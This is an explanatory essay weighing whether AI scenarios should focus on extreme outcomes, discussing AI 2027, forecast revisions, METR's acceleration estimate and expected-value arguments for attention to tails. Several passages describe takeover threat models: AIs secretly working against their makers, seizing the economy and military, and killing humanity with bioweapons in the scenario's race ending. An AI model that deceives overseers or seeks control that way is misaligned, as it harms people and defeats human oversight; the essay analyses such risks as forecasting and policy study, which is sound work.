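# Should AI scenarios concentrate on extreme outcomes?

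## What is the dispute, and which AI scenarios is it about?

Many of the best-known written scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence describe a catastrophe, or progress so fast that it transforms the world within a few years. Defenders of this focus argue that decisions made now matter most in such futures, so writers should give them more attention than their probability alone would justify. Critics argue that it misleads readers about what is likely and diverts planning from more probable futures.

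### Scenarios, forecasts and dates

A scenario describes a course of future events, which its author may or may not present as likely. A forecast states how probable an outcome is, so anyone can later score it against events. For example, a forecaster who gave many events a 20% chance did well if about a fifth of them happened. The research group Convergence Analysis recommends scenarios for AI governance work because it thinks neither experts nor trained forecasters predict AI reliably. It defines scenario planning as evaluating a strategy across several plausible futures. A government can ask whether its competition law would still work if one company led the whole AI field, and learn something from the answer without knowing how likely that situation is.

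The tails of a probability distribution are its far ends, which here means outcomes with very large good or bad effects and low assigned probability. They include both human extinction and a sudden end to poverty and disease. Fast takeoff means a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. The term describes only speed, so a fast takeoff could end well or badly.

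Arguments over dates often turn on the difference between mode and median. The mode is the single most likely value; the median is the value with half the probability on each side. Guesses about when a technology will arrive tend to pull the two apart, because it cannot arrive before today but may take decades or never come. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gave these (invented) chances for the arrival of superhuman AI, and spread the remaining 47% thinly over later years and "never":

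| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 9% | 41% |
| 2030 | 7% | 48% |
| 2031 | 5% | 53% |

This forecaster's mode is 2027, and the median is 2031. A story set in 2027 would use the forecaster's best single guess for the year, even though the forecaster thinks the event is four times as likely to happen after 2027 as not.

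### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is the scenario at the centre of the argument. It narrates the coming years in dated chapters, which cover several months each at first and single months through most of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that held up well. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on the content with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since published another scenario, AI 2040.

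The AI Futures Project story opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, then uses its models for AI research. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and during 2027 they go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. Meanwhile, China steals one of the models. In October 2027 a leaked memo describes signs that the newest model is working against its makers, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to continue.

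In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the AIs gradually take over the economy and the armed forces. In mid-2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess, OpenBrain goes back to a model whose reasoning its staff can read, and humans stay in control, though perhaps only a few of them. Progress is fast in both endings, which reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, by the spring of 2028. The scenario does not cover what happens if the technology takes another twenty years.

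Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of the events) and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, then added the other branch to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they also added it because they wanted to see what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

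The foreword to *AI 2027* gives two justifications for the scenario that imply different standards for judging it, so critics and defenders can both quote it. The foreword states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and AI Futures Project repeats at the end of the slowdown branch that the scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation. But the foreword also likens the task to predicting how a third world war would go, calls it impossible, and defends the attempt by comparing it to the American military's practice of gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. Officers who game out an invasion of Taiwan are not predicting one. Their exercise may be worthwhile even if the chance of war is 5%, and nobody would call it a failure if the war never came. An author who aims at predictive accuracy, however, invites readers to score the forecast against what happens.

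Lifland's own account falls somewhere in between. He told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. They tried to depict what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as when takeoff comes, whether the AIs are misaligned (pursue goals their makers did not intend) and how far governments step in. They filled in the rest knowing that each detail was improbable. As he recalled, for example, the particular goals they gave their AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Any story that detailed is extremely improbable as a whole, so it makes more sense to ask about the class of futures it represents than about the probability of the story itself.

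Lifland also pointed out that a scenario built from the most likely development at each step can end up too normal. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a very strange event each month. An author who writes down the most likely course of each month will always leave such events out, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A scenario is therefore not extreme just because it includes some startling events. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably erred on the side of being too normal.

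On 22 November 2025, *AI 2027*'s authors added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* gives the range of those medians as 2028 to 2035, and a footnote had included the gist from the start. In *Introducing AI 2027*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten at the launch, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying. The group has since moved its dates later and then, as AI Futures Project reported in 2026, earlier again. The authors' median guess was roughly that the takeoff would happen within a single year, though they thought one up to five times slower or faster was plausible. By their estimates, the scenario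 is therefore early in its date and middling in its speed, but it is extreme in the size of what happens.

### A set that makes room for slower worlds

Three months later the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published scenarios in a different format. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five futures with two endings each, and say they are not trying to predict a single outcome. The futures range from a new AI winter, in which investment and interest collapse, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. They differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated control of it is.

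In the slowest scenario, Plateau, developers run out of good training data and private money for ever-larger data centres. In one ending, AI has become just another tool by 2029. In the other, which is worse but still doesn't involve superintelligence, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely downloadable model, hackers use the uncensored versions that follow, and ransomware cripples retailers and town governments. In a second scenario, Big AI, a handful of companies grow very powerful by selling capable assistants that still need human oversight.

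According to the Centre for Future Generations' account of the method, the authors built the five scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international agreement exists. The questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The authors discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the drafts with help from about 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. They did not choose the scenarios by asking which were most likely, and they decided against attaching likelihoods to them. They also left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did not think such worlds unlikely, but they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

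The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes slow futures, but it deliberately emphasizes problems. It also makes at least one claim about likelihood, listing "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" among its main takeaways. Still, it includes scenarios in which the intelligence explosion never happens, while *AI 2027* has none.

### The two cases in brief

Defenders of concentration can take their best short argument from defence planning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, advise officials to stop debating precise probabilities and to plan for futures that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", particularly those for which nobody has prepared. A war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 calls for thorough plans even if officials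 think it improbable. Plans for a hard case often serve in an easier one, they add, while planners tend to settle on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. Applied to AI, the argument rests on an asymmetry. A government that prepares for takeoff in 2027 and meets it in 2040 has wasted some effort. A government that prepares for 2040 and meets it in 2027 may not get to try again. (The RAND report itself asks for a range of futures, with early arrival among them, so it does not support writing about nothing else.)

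Critics argue that military staff know an exercise is an exercise, but someone who comes across a dated, detailed and well-told account of 2027 may take it for a forecast. For its first seven months, AI 2027 kept its qualification on this point in a footnote. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* names several newspapers and magazines that wrongly implied its authors had been confident of the date. Attention is also limited. An official who spends their one afternoon for AI on superintelligence and engineered plagues has no time left for fraud, layoffs and ransomware, none of which needs a breakthrough. If those troubles are much likelier, being unready for them could do more harm in total than being unready for the disaster, even though each one does far less.

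The two arguments are compatible. Extreme futures might well deserve extra thought, and popular stories about them might still give the public a false picture.

### Three claims that people run together

Part of the difficulty is that "scenarios should concentrate on extremes" bundles a statement of fact with two separate judgements:

1. Writers give extreme futures more attention than the probability of those futures warrants.
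2. It is reasonable for a given author to write about an extreme future.
3. It is good for the whole body of published scenarios to lean toward extremes.

Each author can have a good reason to write about an extreme future, and the published set can still contain too many of them. Lifland told AXRP that his team wrote *AI 2027* because people talked about AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked through, step by step, what it would look like. That is a good reason to write the first such scenario, but it weakens with each one that follows and has mostly gone by the tenth. Yet ten authors could each reason well about the importance of the subject, ignore what the others are writing, and all choose fast takeoff, leaving every slower world undescribed.

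A flaw in the published set of scenarios therefore doesn't prove that *AI 2027* is flawed, and praise for *AI 2027* doesn't settle what the next author should write. *AI 2027* seems to recognize this distinction, since it invited people to counter its scenario and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. The Centre for Future Generations instead addressed the problem within a single publication.

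The dispute rests on the claim about attention, only part of which has good support. There is decent evidence that the prominent catastrophe scenarios have been sudden. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, treats rapid takeover as the conventional picture of existential catastrophe from AI, in a line of work that goes back to 2008. It presents gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit, as a recent arrival, though these scenarios also end badly. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the assumptions behind such futures, find that fears once confined to science fiction now shape debates about AI. This suggests the fears are influential, but it doesn't measure how many scenarios are extreme. Some authors openly choose extremes, as Aaronson and Barak did in *Five Worlds of AI* when they said they would concentrate on extreme cases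 and not try to be exhaustive.

Some published scenarios describe moderate futures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four classes of scenario for 2030 from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization. The OECD judges all four plausible, including the slowest, in which progress stalls. Convergence Analysis summarizes work by the economist Anton Korinek that includes a "business as usual" scenario and two scenarios with different dates for human-level AI. In these examples, the tilt toward extreme outcomes looks strongest in single stories written for a wide audience and weakest in sets of scenarios made for officials, but there are too few examples to support a firm conclusion.

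Nobody appears to have counted what share of all published AI scenarios are extreme. A literature review in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) can't supply that figure, because it covers only scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. It does show how readers can be pointed to only the extreme end of a balanced set. Its entry for the Centre for Future Generations links to Take-off, the most extreme of the Centre's five scenarios. That choice suits the review's subject, but it leaves out less extreme scenarios such as Plateau. Anyone doing a proper count would also have to decide whether to count titles, pages or readers. Measured by readers, *AI 2027* might outweigh many official reports combined.

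Even a perfect count would establish only half of the premise, because "more than its probability warrants" also depends on a probability. Suppose nine in ten widely read scenarios depicted a fast takeoff. That share would be eighteen times what is warranted for someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 5%, but only a fifth more than warranted for someone who puts it at 75%. *AI 2027* probably reflects a view closer to the second estimate.

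## Are catastrophe and fast takeoff really unlikely?

Several well-informed forecasters raised their estimates of the extreme futures sharply during 2026, so a critic who calls those futures improbable now has to argue the point. Four different questions get mixed up in that argument:

1. When will AI be able to do AI research without people?
2. How fast will progress run after that?
3. Will a catastrophe follow?
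4. Will events follow one particular story, such as *AI 2027*?

Someone can expect automated researchers in 2027 but only modest gains from them, or expect superintelligence by 2029 and think humans will probably keep control of it.

### Likely classes, unlikely stories

Events will almost certainly not follow *AI 2027* as written. That would be true even if a fast takeoff were likely, because a story adds details to the class of futures it belongs to, and each detail lowers its probability:

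P(story) = P(class) × P(first detail, given the class) × P(second detail, given the class and the first detail) × …

Suppose a fast takeoff has a 50% chance, and a story about one adds 20 details that are each 80% likely given everything before them. The story's probability is 0.5 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.6%. If one of those details is instead as doubtful as the particular goals that *AI 2027* gives its AIs, which Lifland put at 10% or 20%, the probability drops to about 0.1%. *AI 2027* has far more than 20 details, including the theft of a model, a memo leaked in October 2027 and a committee vote of 6–4. The chance of a fast takeoff is still 50%, because one could also happen without the theft, with a leak in March or with a 7–3 vote.

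A scenario can therefore get details wrong without making the general outcome it describes much less likely. If no memo leaks in October 2027, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about that, but a fast takeoff will be about as likely as before. A fast takeoff would look less likely if AI were doing nothing by then to speed up AI research, because nearly every fast-takeoff scenario depends on that speedup.

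Calmer scenarios, such as the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, are also very improbable in their details, for the same reason. So pointing out that the plot of *AI 2027* is unlikely does little to show that scenario writers favour improbable futures. Critics need to show that the whole class of futures with catastrophe or fast takeoff is improbable.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

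A story as detailed as *AI 2027* is bound to be false as a whole, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded its speed instead. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. Progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging over individual predictions rather than categories of them gives a pace of 75% instead of 65%.

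In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A grade of 65% therefore meant a delay of a year or two, and the takeoff would still have been fast. July's data raised the grade to about 75%, and in August the group's estimate was 70–90%.

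The group also publishes forecasts, which are separate from the scenario. By January 2026 its forecast dates were later than when *AI 2027* came out. It then moved them earlier twice, as reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The table shows the forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

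| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision came mainly from work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he reduced the task length he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

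In August the group added a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess over 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. (Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier because it combined several methods.)

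There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. In August Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The August dates are also based on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a voluntary pause would make them later.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

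The group made its biggest revision after a single METR report. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

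The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, was not the cause.

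The number is uncertain. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger, and progress on tasks that a computer can grade may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion. METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

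Some earlier evidence also supports the claim that progress sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the result provides little evidence about whether AI was doing the research.

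On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In those figures, progress is 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. By the update's estimate, this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That is compatible with the scenario's overall grade of 70–90%, because the grade averages many measures and the new comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress.

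The authors now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their methods give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from using only the runs of their computer model that match the 1.7 figure, and the latest comes from extending the trend in what AI company staff say about their own speedup.

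The 1.7 figure surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given a speedup that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. Either the model was too slow or METR's estimate is too high, and the group's preliminary search for errors in the model produced no firm answer. Because the estimate is so imprecise, forecasters should probably move only part of the way toward it. If the right overall figure were 1.4, for example, the same 80% share would put the AI-driven speedup at about 1.3, the top of the range that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

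### What people outside the group expect

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thought the revision went in the right direction but a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (18 November 2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He pointed out that small changes in the rate of acceleration make a large difference to the date.

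The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he said he expected superintelligence by 2030. One objection he answered came from a commenter who used AI at work every day and wrote that this was "not what I am seeing at all".

Broad surveys give much later dates. Sarma and colleagues describe *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that was conducted in 2023 and published in 2025. The researchers surveyed gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain that way, and the wording of a question can shift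 the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The median date for outperforming humans was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted one year before.

This survey is better evidence that AI researchers disagree than that the November forecasters are wrong, because its participants answered three years before METR's assessment. It is still a useful check against giving too much weight to agreement among people who publish detailed takeoff forecasts, since most of them thought the subject urgent enough to work on. Even so, the surveyed researchers as a group gave a 10% chance to machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027.

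### How fast progress would run afterwards

An automated researcher does not guarantee a fast takeoff. The argument that it would lead to one starts from Ajeya Cotra's estimate, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), of how much faster researchers must already be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation uses effective compute, which *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model with older methods. A developer that doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result has quadrupled its effective compute.

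Cotra's estimate has three steps:

1. Only better algorithms can explain the acceleration if training compute is growing no faster than before. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit each per year. To get from two units to four, algorithms must now contribute three. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate of algorithmic progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work as if they were four to nine times faster.
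3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

She calls this very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff informally report. If better AI speeds up researchers further, and they build better AI sooner, extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year.

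The loop might also weaken. Ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and somebody still has to build the computers that experiments need. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that training data make it easier to improve AI up to the human level than beyond it. He adds that an AI that beats experts may do so by being vastly superhuman at some skills and very bad at others, while real genius needs all the skills together. In August the AI Futures Project itself made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model, to allow for the time it takes to train a new AI on each set of improvements. In February Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

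The disagreement is now narrower than the public argument suggests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo. Erdil is a relative sceptic, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Both thought the gap was not huge and that society needs a plan for such an explosion either way.

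### Whether a catastrophe would follow

On 16 November, Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of AI taking over within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk of takeover within three years near 50% if the companies fail to take proactive steps.

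Christiano's answers imply that, if a takeover requires superintelligence, superintelligence developed at full speed would lead to one well over 30% of the time. His one-third chance of superintelligence is conditional on developers not slowing down, whereas his 10% chance of a takeover seems to include cases where they do. The figure to divide by one-third is therefore the one for full-speed development, "significantly more than" 10%. He was also talking about AI taking over or disempowering humanity, which people might survive, so his figures are not estimates of the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which almost everyone dies.

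Rapid progress does not by itself show that a catastrophe is close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration estimate, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It also said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz is very worried about superintelligence but thought humanity was unlikely to pass the point of no return during 2027.

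Someone can accept that superintelligence is coming soon and still doubt that it would cause extinction, because four things would all have to go wrong. Training has to give the AIs goals that conflict with human survival. Later attempts to correct those goals have to fail. Any early misbehaviour has to go unnoticed or unpunished, and the AIs have to win a conflict with humans. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the chance of extinction would be about 6%.

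The sceptic's conclusion depends on the failures being independent, which is a weak assumption because the safeguards could fail for the same reasons. A company that skimps on training because it is racing its competitors is also likely to skimp on corrections and explain away the warnings. If the first failure has a 50% chance but raises the chance of each of the three later ones to 80%, the chance of all four is about 26%.

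No superintelligence has existed before, so past cases can't settle the question, and experts disagree about what present systems can teach us. Erdil and Kokotajlo argued over how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Christiano thinks no current approach on its own has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those questions had no one-year deadline, so the answers can't be compared directly with Christiano's 10%, but they show that many AI researchers already gave catastrophe a substantial chance in 2023.

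### What follows at 2%, 20% and 50%

Suppose 80% (an invented figure) of widely read scenarios depict a fast takeoff, and a reader assigns one of these three probabilities to a fast takeoff within the period the scenarios cover.

If fast takeoff has a 2% chance of happening, critics are right that it gets far more attention than its probability warrants, by a factor of forty. Defenders would then need a very strong argument that such futures matter more than others. An estimate of 2% can be reasonable for something narrow, such as human extinction by the end of 2027, but it is much harder to defend for an intelligence explosion by 2029. Even Erdil, the sceptic in his debate with Kokotajlo, gives that about a 20% chance.

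If fast takeoff has a 20% chance of happening, its share of scenarios is still four times its probability, but the objection is weaker. Defenders only have to show that a scenario about fast takeoff does four times as much good as one about a slower takeoff. A one-in-five chance is also too large to leave to specialists in rare disasters. Leaving fast takeoff out of a set of scenarios would be as misleading as including only fast takeoffs.

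If fast takeoff has a 50% chance, an author who writes about it is describing an ordinary expectation, not a tail outcome. The critics' better complaint would then be that slower futures are underrepresented, with half the probability but only a fifth of the scenarios. Mowshowitz makes the same point about plans. He says a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they take longer.

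A reader can consider fast takeoff plausible and still think catastrophe is unlikely. For example, if fast takeoff has a 50% chance of happening and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, the chance of catastrophe by that route is 10%. Someone who accepts those numbers could find the 2027 chapters of *AI 2027* a fair picture of what may be coming and still think that writers describe the end of humanity far too often.

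## Why might an improbable future deserve more writing than its probability suggests?

People use scenarios to decide what to do, as well as to see what is likely. A good decision depends on how much it would change each future as well as on how probable that future is. People buy smoke alarms for houses that will probably never burn down, because in a fire the alarm may save their lives. Similarly, someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may have good reason to want more than 5% of scenarios to describe one.

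### Probability times difference

The standard way to combine a future's probability with its stakes is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the effect of a choice in each possible future by that future's probability and adding up the results. Suppose a government is considering a system for shutting down data centres in an AI emergency. In an ordinary world, the system wastes a little money. In a disrupted world, with serious but limited accidents, it does some good. In a catastrophe, it prevents most of the harm.

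| World | Probability | Effect of the precaution | Probability × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | −1 | −0.80 |
| Disrupted | 15% | +5 | +0.75 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | +100 | +5.00 |
| Total | 100% | | +4.95 |

The precaution is worth having, but without the last world the total would be −0.05. An official who studied only the ordinary and disrupted worlds would therefore wrongly reject it, even though those two worlds cover 95% of the probability.

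If writers divide their pages in proportion to the size of these products, ignoring the minus sign, the catastrophe gets 5.00 out of 6.55, or about 76%, which is fifteen times its probability. This is the simplest argument for concentrating on extreme outcomes. It depends on leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular future occurs. A future is decision-relevant if the choice at hand changes its outcome by a lot, weighted by how probable the future is. If nobody could prevent or soften the catastrophe, the effect in that row would be zero, and the catastrophe would get no pages under this argument, however terrible it was.

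Some critics of the attention given to AI risk accept the principle. The economist Robin Hanson starts from probability: if the future is important enough for a hundred books of scenarios, he told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, each scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves a book. A 5% catastrophe would then get five. But according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he would add "some kicker for extremity of consequences". His disagreement with the defenders is about the size of the kicker. He did not think AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would, and he thought AI risk took up far too large a share of the people thinking seriously about the future. (He also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, which looks much less plausible after the forecasts of 2026, but his rule for dividing attention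 does not depend on the date.)

Some pages should go to other futures, even though a page counts for most when it is about the catastrophe, because returns diminish. The hundredth story about an AI takeover teaches less than the first. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that in a field with many separate problems, some far harder than others, each doubling of effort tends to bring roughly the same benefit. If the study of futures works like this, the next page about a future is worth that future's probability times its effect, divided by the number of pages already written about it. An editor who keeps moving pages to wherever the next one is worth most would then end up with 76% of them on the catastrophe.

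The shares depend on how quickly returns diminish. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, a blog post, assumes a milder decline, in which quadrupling the effort doubles the benefit. In its simulations, a planner who knew the probabilities did best by giving each scenario a share that rose roughly with the square of its probability. When the planner's probabilities were pure guesswork, an even spread did best, which with three worlds means a third each. The post leaves out stakes. If the planner knew the probabilities and multiplied each by the scenario's effect before squaring, the catastrophe would get about 95% of the pages.

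In this example, all of these methods give the catastrophe far more than 5% of the pages. They support giving it extra space, but their results vary too widely, from a third to 95%, to justify any particular share.

### Imagining only a few outcomes

Real choices have far too many possible outcomes to list, so people imagine a few and judge from those. If there were only three outcomes, and people could estimate the probability and value of each, they could calculate the expected value without any scenarios. The argument for concentrating on extreme outcomes is therefore about which few outcomes people should imagine.

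Statisticians face a similar problem when they simulate rare events, and one of their solutions is importance sampling. They examine some cases more often than they occur, then correct the results with weights. According to Hesterberg (1995), *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, the technique was first used for small probabilities in nuclear shielding. Very few particles get through a thick shield, so a simulation that follows typical particles spends nearly all its time on ones that stop inside. The physicist Herman Kahn, who did that early work, also brought the technique to military planners. *Monte Carlo* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), which explains it, was a draft chapter for a book called *Military Planning in an Uncertain World*. Five years later Kahn published *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, and he is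 now better known for his writing on nuclear war.

*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) applies importance sampling to human judgement. Psychologists usually treat people's habit of dwelling on extreme events, such as terrorist attacks, as a mistake. Lieder and colleagues argue that the habit can be a good use of limited time. They call an event "extreme" if it makes one choice turn out much better than another. Imagining that two lottery tickets both win $1,000, for example, doesn't help a person choose between them.

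The paper's first example is Russian roulette with a six-round revolver. The player has a five-in-six chance of a thrill worth +1 and a one-in-six chance of death, valued at minus one billion. Suppose someone decides by imagining outcomes in proportion to their probability, which the paper calls representative sampling. They may imagine several survivals in a row and agree to play. To decline at least 99.99% of the time, they would have to imagine 51 games, because the chance of imagining 51 survivals in a row, (5/6)⁵¹, is just under 0.01%.

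Rarer disasters are much easier to miss when imagining representative outcomes. Lieder and colleagues consider a choice like riding a motorcycle without a helmet, where the same disaster has a one-in-a-million chance and no other outcome matters much. The expected loss is about 1,000, so the rider should wear the helmet. But a rider would have to imagine almost 700,000 representative trips to have a 50% chance of encountering the disaster at least once.

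Suppose people imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its effect. In Russian roulette, they think of death first more than 99.99% of the time, so imagining a single game is enough. In the helmet example, one imagined trip includes the disaster more than 99.8% of the time.

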